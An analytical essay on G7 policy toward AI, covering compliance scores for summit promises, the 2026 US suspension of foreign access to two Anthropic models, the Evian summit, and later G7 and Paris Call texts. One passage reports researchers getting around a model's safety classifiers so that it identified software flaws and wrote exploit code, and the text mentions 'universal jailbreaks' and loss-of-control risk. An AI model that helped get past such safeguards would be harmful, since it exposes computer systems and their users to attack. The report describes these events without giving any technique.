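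They found that members were more likely to comply when ministers had met before the summit (by 30 percent), when the G7 had set up a body of officials on the subject (22 percent), and when the member was hosting (19 percent). These percentages probably refer to odds, in which case a body of officials would raise the chance of a promise being kept from 50 percent to about 55. Mentioning democracy or human rights had a much larger effect, at 105 percent, though it is hard to believe that adding those words to a promise would make a government keep it. The Hiroshima AI process followed a ministers' meeting and had its own working group, so its high score fits the pattern.

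Digital subjects also did well in this analysis, whereas Scott found below-average compliance with digital promises. The two analyses covered different periods and used different methods. Rapson and Kirton's model explained only 7.3 percent of the variation in G7 compliance, and they write that the rest may come from unknown factors or be purely random.

### Do easy promises score well?

A compliance score does not measure how ambitious a promise was. A government that promises to explore an issue and does so gets the same +1 as one that promises to close its coal plants and does so. Leaders who made only promises they were sure to keep would score 100 percent, even if those promises changed nothing.

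The G7 Research Group classes promises to consider, monitor, assess or attend a meeting as "low binding", and "continue to explore ways" surely belongs with them. But the percentages are not adjusted for how binding each promise is.

Two promises on critical minerals from Kananaskis suggest that wording can affect a promise's score. The promise to "continue to support" responsible mining projects scored 81 percent. The promise to develop a roadmap for a standards-based minerals market, with minimum criteria that sellers would have to meet, scored 31 percent, the lowest of the 20. No member got full marks on it, and three got −1. But G7 energy ministers issued a roadmap in Toronto in October 2025, so the low score may reflect strict scoring of each member's actions as much as a demanding promise.

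Promises on AI show a similar contrast. In 2021 the G20 leaders promised to "advance the implementation" of their AI principles. About eight months later, Canada, France and Germany had earned only partial marks, while Italy and Japan had full ones, according to the G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2022). Interim scores usually rise later, so the partial marks are weak evidence. But all five had received full marks for exploring ways to share research.

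Data on the wider G20 give mixed support to the idea that governments keep easy promises more often. Rapson and Kirton found that G20 members were less likely to keep promises that mentioned a date or a sum of money, where failure is easier to see. But members were more likely to keep promises made in more binding language, perhaps because governments use such language when they already mean to act.

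Some demanding G7 promises have also scored well. At Cornwall, the leaders promised to share at least 870 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine within a year, and Kieffer and Regimbal gave all eight members full marks. They scored a promise to end new government support for most coal power abroad by the end of 2021 at 88 percent. A high score therefore does not prove that a promise was easy to keep. One has to judge that from the promise itself, and most of the AI promises with scores were undemanding.

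From these scores, Kirton concludes that what G7 leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". This is a fair description of the few AI promises the group has assessed. Governments mostly did not ignore the AI text from Charlevoix, even though President Trump disowned the communiqué within hours. But the scores cannot show that governments acted because their leaders promised, as Kirton's sentence suggests. The analysts do not estimate what a government would have done without the summit, and several of the actions they credited were already under way. A score for retraining or research exchanges also cannot predict whether a government would keep a promise that its AI companies opposed.

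### What a measurable promise on frontier AI would look like

The Toronto method works best when a promise specifies who must do what, by when, and what would count as failure. At Evian in June 2026, the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models (quoted in Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). A lenient analyst could give full marks for a joint workshop, while a strict one could withhold them until every member used the same tests.

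The leaders could instead have made a promise about stolen models, a subject on which the EU and California already have different rules. For example:

- By 31 December 2027, each member will name one public authority and legally require companies that offer a frontier model in its territory to report any theft of the model's weights within five days.
- The members' AI institutes will publish a joint list of the models this covers and update it twice a year.
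- Every six months, each authority will publish how many reports it received and how many were late.

A member would get +1 if the law was in force and its authority had published the figures on time. It would get 0 if it had named an authority but reporting was still voluntary, or if the law had passed but was not yet in force. Otherwise it would get −1. An analyst could score each member from the law and the published figures alone, without deciding whether a youth employment scheme was relevant.

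The analysts should also record each member's rules on the day of the promise. The EU's code of practice already sets a five-day deadline for reporting such thefts, so the EU could score well without changing much. Counting separately the members that introduced or tightened their rules afterwards would give better evidence of the summit's effect. Even that would measure only what governments require. If an authority received no reports, there might have been no thefts, or companies might have failed to detect or report them.

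A promise this exact would probably lower the G7's average compliance on AI, which gives leaders a reason to avoid it. Some leaders also could not guarantee that a law would pass, since an American president cannot make Congress pass one. But they could promise to submit a bill by a fixed date, as the German delegation did at Bonn in 1978. Such a promise does not guarantee a law, but anyone can check whether the government kept it.

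## Why did access to American models dominate the 2026 Evian summit?

On 12 June 2026, three days before the leaders met at Evian, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Citizens of the other six G7 countries lost access on the same terms as citizens of China or Russia. Discussion of AI at the summit therefore centred on who may use American models and on what conditions. The leaders adopted no text on the question. The controls ended on 30 June after talks between Anthropic and the American government.

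The leaders spent most of their meetings on the war in Ukraine and a tentative deal to end the Iran war rather than on AI, according to *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026), an Associated Press live report in Arab News.

### The American order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems, could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who found a small gap in them would probably still not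 reach anything dangerous.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". A bank in New York would therefore have had to keep a French engineer from using the models while American colleagues still could. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

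Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

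The government had a better argument than this one report. Behind its filters, Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, and Anthropic thought that someone would probably eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of those abilities. But that would be a reason to withdraw the model from everybody, because Americans can commit cybercrime too, and a foreign spy can use an American's account.

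The order also conflicted with a policy that President Trump had adopted ten days earlier. His executive order of 2 June let developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement on one company by letter. Kirton merges the two measures when he writes that Trump signed an executive order banning foreign access.

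Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). That quarrel may have made officials quicker to act. Afterwards, though, in an interview published on 19 June, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat (Bloomberg, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

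Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order working with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

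### What the allies feared

Few Europeans had been using Mythos, so they lost less from the order than the reaction suggests. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had received Mythos and that the EU was still asking for access to study it. Europeans did lose Fable 5, but so did Americans. The order also put in doubt Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

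The larger loss was confidence that American technology would stay available. Euronews (2026) said the order confirmed a long-held European fear that the Americans could shut off their most powerful technology at a moment's notice. Brussels accepted that the risks of powerful AI could justify restrictions, but said the restrictions should not discriminate against trusted partners.

Speaking in Ireland on 14 June, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that other countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He connected this to his wider aim of making Canada less dependent on the American market, which takes more than 70 percent of Canada's exports.

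Kirton argues that the leaders had received two shocks from the United States. The first was Mythos, which revealed how vulnerable their governments' and companies' computer systems were, and the second was the order. Together, these shocks explain why access mattered more at Evian than it would have for an ordinary product. A government that believes attackers will soon have tools like Mythos wants its own banks and power companies to have them first, and the order had just shown that the only supplier could be made to stop providing them.

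### Lunch with the executives

Before the order, France had invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch on 17 June, the summit's last day. Tanner and colleagues call their presence unprecedented, but Kirton points out that leaders had held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy was host. The Evian session was the second of its kind and the first devoted solely to AI.

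The guests included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the three best-known developers of frontier models. Meta and Salesforce also sent executives. France made sure that every G7 country had a company at the summit, including Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. Sarvam AI came from India, one of the guest countries. Bitter reads the list as a sign that the other members wanted AI industries of their own. Several of the executives competed with the American companies whose models the leaders were discussing.

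Trump brought Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He sat beside Altman and opposite Amodei, whose models his administration had taken offline five days earlier. The lunch lasted more than two hours, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said nobody addressed the suspension "head-on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The attendees discussed how much countries depend on one another's supply chains and mentioned China several times.

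#### A coalition and a forum

Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relays CNBC's reporting from anonymous sources, Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on the dangers of cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. He also proposed "structured access" to frontier models, and trade in chips and other critical components that would exclude China.

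Altman asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate. He told the leaders not to leave these decisions to companies like his own: "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules" (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

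Comments by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made Altman's forum look more like Amodei's coalition, although the forum sounds more open. Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Under such an arrangement, countries would have to adopt the common standards to be sure of access to the models.

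Such a bargain would make staying outside an AI agreement a real disadvantage, which the Hiroshima code has never done. The Financial Action Task Force gained much of its influence in a similar way, but its members assess one another by a published procedure. At Evian, nobody proposed a rule to stop Washington from withdrawing a model from a country that had met every standard.

Mensch objected for another reason. He told POLITICO that a company can become "unassailable" in foreign markets by owning and enforcing the standards, and that American firms tend to ask others to trust them to write the rules and then export them. He had an interest in the outcome, since Mistral would gain if European customers stopped relying on American suppliers. The American companies had an interest too, since they would find it easier to meet standards based on the tests they already use. Victor Riparbelli,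 who runs Synthesia, thought standards were the most realistic thing for the governments to agree on. Cohere's Aidan Gomez told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2026), that the consensus was "we need something".

#### What the leaders wanted

President Emmanuel Macron put the case for access most forcefully. He thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He argued mainly from American interests, saying nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He also said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

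Carney had talked of diversifying three days earlier, but at the lunch he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to the sources relayed by The Next Web. The two positions are compatible, because a country that can't replace American models for years has good reason to seek a say in the rules for them while it looks for other suppliers.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen avoided criticising the order and praised American efforts to make AI firms introduce powerful models responsibly. She argued that European and American financial systems are so closely connected that both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models. The argument is strong on cybersecurity, since an attack on a European bank could spread to American ones. Chancellor Friedrich Merz also favoured engaging with Washington to keep the benefits of AI available to all countries,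 according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, made the broadest claim. He said that democratic nations should have access to frontier models to protect critical infrastructure, because no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are. He also wanted common standards and testing frameworks, and cited civil aviation and shipping as industries with successful global rules, according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026). His argument is hard to reconcile with limiting access to a select group of countries, because if every country's security depends on every other's, excluding poorer countries or non-democracies also leaves a weakness.

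Trump promised nothing on access. After the lunch he said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine" (Holland, 2026, *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’*). He called AI "the biggest thing ever" and said it could be both great and bad, and that the United States was leading China.

Macron announced more than the others had publicly agreed to. He said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) that a number of democracies would build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" over the following months to set common standards and share information on cybersecurity. Ministers were to continue the work in September. He did not say which democracies would take part or who would lead.

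### The trusted partners scheme

The most direct response to the order was a plan to exempt some foreigners from it. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegates raised the idea with American representatives, mainly Lutnick. A limited number of "trusted partners" would get access to the most advanced American models to strengthen their cyberdefences. The Financial Times first reported the talks, and three diplomats confirmed them to Rose and colleagues. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

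If Washington trusted countries, every bank in Germany might qualify, and the German government could negotiate over access and perhaps lose it. If Washington trusted companies, American officials could approve one German bank and refuse another, and the German government might have no say. A scheme for countries would also be harder to carry out under an order based on nationality, because a bank in Frankfurt employs people from many countries and Anthropic had just found that it could not distinguish its users by nationality.

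Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that either version would divide the West into tiers, with one ally getting broad access, another less, and a third none. The objection is sound, but the alternative in June was worse for the allies because the order denied access to all of them. France evidently preferred tiered access to a ban. Macron had already discussed options with Amodei and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

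Washington neither accepted nor rejected the idea in public. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* quoted a White House official, who said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on the security concerns. On 16 June, the conservative American site Human Events relayed a report that the administration would not give G7 allies access (*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can refuse access now while discussing a scheme for the future.

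On 17 June Macron predicted progress in the coming weeks, and Fable 5 returned two weeks later. The order in which users regained access suggests that the summit was not the reason. American organisations were the first to get a model back, which is not what one would expect if pressure from allies had brought about the change. Anthropic attributes the return to its new classifier and its work with the government. Lutnick likewise said that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Allied complaints may have made Washington keener to settle quickly, but there is no direct evidence of this.

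Once the controls were gone, foreigners no longer needed an exemption to use Fable 5, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. At the start of July the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, though it already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar OpenAI product, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Days earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for chips and critical minerals, but cooperating on American priorities had not yet given them access to the most advanced model. The Commerce Department also kept the power to restrict access again.

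No G7 agreement on trusted partners appears to have followed by early December 2026. The American government instead decided on access one model at a time. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

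The name survived in an American "trusted partner" programme, which lets companies use the most advanced models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood outside the administration. The programme resembles the version of the Evian idea in which Washington chooses companies, and it gives G7 governments no right to claim access for their citizens.

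### What the leaders signed

None of the nine statements the leaders adopted at Evian is devoted to frontier AI or deals with access to American models. This is partly because the sherpas had only a weekend between the order and the opening dinner. But the leaders could respond quickly when they agreed, as they did when they unanimously welcomed the American deal with Iran before the two countries had formally signed it. A statement on access would have required Trump to accept criticism of his order, or at least a limit on the order.

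The fullest passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including those for the financial sector, productivity and jobs. These discussions are to include financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders also ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more.

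This gives officials a reason to meet, and banks are a sensible place to start, given what Mythos can do. But the leaders set no deadline and asked for no report. Stargardter wrote that the leaders would task officials with "assessing" the effects of frontier models, but the text requires less than that, and officials could satisfy it by holding a discussion.

In the same statement the leaders call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". That sentence is about energy and other commodities, although it could look like a rebuke of the American order issued five days earlier. The leaders also promise to reduce excessive dependencies in critical technologies, after a complaint about unfair subsidies and overcapacity, which is the G7's usual language for China. Either principle would have covered the dispute over Anthropic's models if the leaders had applied it to one another.

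Most of what the G7 leaders agreed on AI is in their call for a safer digital space for minors. They ask chatbot providers to build in protective default settings, parental controls and age checks. They also support industry work on identifying AI-generated content, and say that providers must detect and remove sexual abuse material. The Council of the EU's timeline, *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*, lists Evian under the heading of safer AI for children and young people.

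In the call on minors, the purpose of the "impartial evaluations" of AI models is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter omits this purpose when listing the evaluations, along with shared data and common methods of assessment, among the things that all the leaders agreed to. The omission makes the summit's results on AI sound more ambitious than they were, as if the leaders had promised to test frontier models independently, which is close to what Altman had asked for at lunch.

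The leaders state that science and policymaking benefit from such evaluations and that they will work with others to support them, but the sentence is not worded as a promise. Its description of the evaluations would cover a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm among teenagers, but not a test of whether Mythos 5 can hack into a bank.

The leaders were more specific about follow-up on protecting minors than on frontier AI, asking ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders left the Hiroshima process out of all nine texts.

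## What have G7 governments done about frontier AI since Evian?

The G7 governments appear to have adopted no joint text devoted to frontier AI since the Evian summit. In a chair's statement on 20 October 2026, France raised the danger of losing control of AI systems and suggested a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response. On 9 November President Macron presented a separate declaration, the Paris Call, with firmer promises on testing, but Canada was the only other G7 government among its first signatories. The United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, does not seem to have announced any plans for AI.

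### What every member accepted in May

The October statement builds on a declaration that the digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May, two weeks before the American order against Anthropic. All seven members and the EU took part, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

In the declaration, the G7 ministers put secure AI first among four priorities and adoption second, but most of their practical results concern adoption. These include a tool to help small firms judge whether they are ready for AI and a shared vocabulary for describing how "open" a model is. On risk, the ministers promised to hold talks with the OECD and the international network of AI institutes before the French presidency ends, to make the members' risk assessment methods easier to compare.

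Comparability matters because the same label can mean different things. One country's institute might rate a model by how much it helps a beginner write an attack program, and another's by whether it can carry out a whole attack alone. Both institutes might call the model high-risk, but neither government could rely on the other's test.

The ministers named misuse and "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as sources of risk, and wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. They did not mention frontier models, incidents or loss of control. The text took months to negotiate, and AI's energy use was a key sticking point with the United States. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* quotes the French digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, as saying it would be "highly ambitious" to expect very precise American action on energy use. She considered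 it a success that the United States had accepted the need to discuss the subject.

### Did the ministers meet in September?

After Evian, Macron said that ministers would continue the work on common standards in September. They talked that month, though apparently not at a formal meeting. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board", which would evaluate AI models before their release. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries four days earlier, and that warnings about AI risks had caused global alarm in the preceding weeks. These talks do not seem to have produced a joint text. The formal meeting took place online on 20 October, and 春夏冬 describes it as the follow-up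 to both the May meeting and the summit.

The week before Solomon's announcement, Prime Minister Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. That board, which Carney once chaired, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards and watch for dangers to the financial system. It does not inspect individual banks or approve their products. A board that evaluated each frontier model before release would therefore do much more than the Financial Stability Board does, and much more than what came out of the October meeting. It would need staff able to run the tests and developers willing to hand over unreleased systems.

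### The statement of 20 October

France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the meeting. The other members and the OECD attended throughout, while five guest countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) joined only for a discussion of protecting minors online. France issued its chair's statement on the other item, the security of frontier AI. 春夏冬 describes the statement in detail, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

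The statement distinguishes risks that come from the models from risks that come from their users. The models can have cybersecurity problems, and they can behave in unintended ways that could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the control of the people responsible for them. Malicious users can use the models to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

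The October text repeats what the ministers accepted in May on misuse and adds loss of control. On loss of control, it goes further than the Hiroshima Code, which only calls for developers to test whether models can copy themselves or train other models. But the Code lists nuclear weapons among the dangers to test for, and the May and October texts do not.

The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before they deploy a model or put it on the market. The statement is mild because it only records a discussion of possible measures, and the Code has called for testing before release since 2023. The statement also says that the members' approaches are converging in several respects.

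The passage on information sharing could have more practical effect. The statement calls for members to coordinate how they identify and understand the risks and incidents connected with frontier models, and how they share information about them. At present a developer may have to report an incident to both the EU's AI Office and California under different definitions and deadlines, and no G7 rule requires either authority to warn the Japanese or Canadian government. But the statement seems to leave open what counts as an incident, who should pass on the report and how quickly.

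France also did not take up Canada's idea of a new board. The statement recommends using existing work, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. It names the members' own AI bodies and their international network, the main standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima Reporting Framework. 春夏冬 points out that the text is about managing frontier AI across borders, not halting its development, which some Japanese opposition politicians want.

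### Who stands behind the statement?

Every member adopted the May declaration, so all seven governments can be held to its promise of talks on risk assessment. The October document was a chair's statement, for which only France is answerable. The United States and Italy would therefore not break any promise made in October if they never shared an incident report.

There are two plausible reasons for choosing this form. A negotiated declaration takes months, and the ministers had one online meeting on a subject that had become urgent. The form also meant that any member that disliked the language on loss of control did not have to accept or block it. Both reasons may have mattered, but no public account establishes which mattered more.

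Most of the statement describes what the ministers discussed or what the members could consider. But it attributes to the French presidency alone the view that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so their opportunities and risks are inherently global. The claim is fairly harmless, so France would have had little reason to present it as its own view if every member had agreed. Nearly the same sentence appears three weeks later in the Paris Call, which the United States did not sign.

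### A high-level group and the four it would connect

The best-known proposal in the statement is a dedicated high-level group to help the G7's separate tracks coordinate, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several fields at once. The members have not decided to create it. According to 春夏冬, the statement presents the group as one of several options they could consider, and lists in a footnote four existing channels on which closer coordination could build.

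| Channel | Who takes part | Main work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | The digital track | Ministers' declarations and the Hiroshima process |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | Minimum contents of a "bill of materials" for AI |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Statement on AI and cybersecurity, September 2025 |
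| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | The foreign affairs track | Apparently nothing published specifically on AI |

The cybersecurity agencies have produced the most concrete document. In May 2026 they published the minimum that an AI system's software bill of materials, a list of its components, should contain. Germany and Italy had negotiated this minimum under the Canadian presidency. If a widely used component is found to have a flaw, a hospital with a good list can check within minutes whether its own system uses that component. The list helps much less with a frontier model that is dangerous because of what it can do, since every component may be working as intended.

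In its declaration of 27 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) warned that attackers were already using large language models and that AI systems were also becoming targets. It recommended "smart, efficient patching", in which organisations repair the most critical flaws first. This is sensible when a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Most of the group's advice on AI is for people defending systems, and the group leaves it to others to decide when a developer should release such a model.

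The finance group's advice has stayed more general. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor AI, promote collaboration between public bodies, companies and universities, and deal early with the cyber risks that AI may bring to finance.

The four might need connecting in an emergency. For example, a developer might warn that thieves have just copied its newest model, which can break into a payment system that banks use in all seven countries. The cybersecurity agencies would have to get the flaw repaired, and the financial authorities would have to decide what to tell the banks and when. If the thieves worked for a government, diplomats would deal with that government. The officials who know most about the model would probably be in the digital track or at a national AI institute. Each group could do its job well and still cause harm, for instance if a central bank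 alerted the public before the agencies had a repair ready.

A high-level group could settle the order of these steps if its members were senior enough to instruct several ministries. 春夏冬 notes that Japan would have to arrange in advance how its own ministries work together, and other governments would face the same problem. The four listed channels oddly omit the trade ministers' track, although the dispute that overshadowed Evian was over an American export restriction. A group drawn only from those channels might have had little to say about that dispute.

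### The Paris Call

Before the G7 had settled its own arrangements, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Some attended at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Six governments signed the Paris Call that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). So did four non-profits, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the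 United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

#### Three commitments

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would use shared standards, tools and methods to address misuse and the dangers of models that become more autonomous or pursue the wrong aims, including loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and results.

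Reporting test results in a standard format would provide the comparable data that the Hiroshima questionnaire lacks. A bank could see, for example, that one model broke into 40 of 100 test programs and another into 15. But the signatories still have to agree on the tests, and a company could withhold its most worrying results by calling them sensitive.

Another commitment makes everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. This wording is stronger than any in the Hiroshima Code, but its effect depends on such standards existing. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the US government, which has the most direct power over them, has not signed.

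Macron's summary of the day also includes better sharing of alerts after a serious incident. His government had asked the G7 in October for a common approach on this subject. According to Stanciuc, the companies also promised ways to shut down their models. The Hiroshima Code contains no such promise.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc points out that the companies accepted no shared limits on risk. A developer that tolerates a high score on a cyberattack test and one that does not could therefore both sign, just as both could follow the Hiroshima Code. The objection is fair, although published results would at least let others see how much the two developers differed.

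The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas where results are urgent. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada lists only the first three. The organisers were still updating the statement, so the difference may be accidental, but it matters because verification would mean checking whether developers had done what they said.

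#### Its relation to the G7

The Paris Call cites the Hiroshima process and the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the work it builds on, but it is not a G7 document. It appears to be the platform for democracies that Macron announced at Evian. Few other G7 members have backed it, and one government that has, Bahrain's, is not democratic.

| | G7 ministers, 29 May | Chair's statement, 20 October | Paris Call, 9 November |
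|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | Every member | France | Six governments, ten companies and four non-profits |
| Misuse for weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological | The same | The same, and nuclear |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A possible result of unintended behaviour | A risk to evaluate and manage |
| Evaluation | Talks on comparing methods | Possible measures at every stage | A common framework and published findings |
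| Incidents | Not mentioned | A coordinated approach to sharing information | Better sharing of alerts |

The Paris Call is the most specific of the three texts, but France and Canada are the only G7 governments that back it. In June, Macron had wanted to keep the G7 from becoming a "6+1", but he went ahead with the call without an American signature. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign either.

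Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral, Sakana AI and Synthesia, which France had invited to Evian, all signed the Paris Call. Four of them come from Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, whose governments had not signed. None of the six is as prominent a developer of frontier models as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so some of the promises would require less of them.

The text remains open to other signatories, and a missing signature does not prove that a government opposed it. Four days before the Paris meeting, Japan and France discussed AI security in Tokyo at their first ICT policy talks in nearly two years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). After the Paris meeting, the British government said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

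The G7 was still producing joint texts. Its foreign ministers, including the American one, met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued a joint declaration that covered Ukraine and Iran, which was published the next day (G7, 2026). France could therefore still agree on a text with the United States that week, but it did not present the Paris Call as a text for the G7 to adopt.

Google and Meta had made some safety promises at the White House at the end of September. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes the text signed there as a "moral" agreement by AI companies to control themselves. Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic thus accepted both the American and the French texts, while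 Google and Meta accepted only the American one. Their reasons are not public, but refusing the American government is riskier for them because it can stop their exports.

### The handover to the United States

France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026. In May the digital ministers welcomed the incoming American presidency and looked forward to "continued cooperation", but they gave it no task on AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group scheduled a second meeting for the autumn to finish its work before the United States takes over the group. By early December the United States appeared to have published no AI agenda for its presidency.

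If France does not get the members to agree on the high-level group in December, the United States, as the next chair, will decide whether to bring it up again. The group could be very useful to the other members if the United States wanted it, because American officials are likely to learn first what American developers have built. But President Trump's administration has so far preferred to deal with the companies directly, through arrangements that do not need the G7: the September agreement, access to models before release and its own trusted partner programme.

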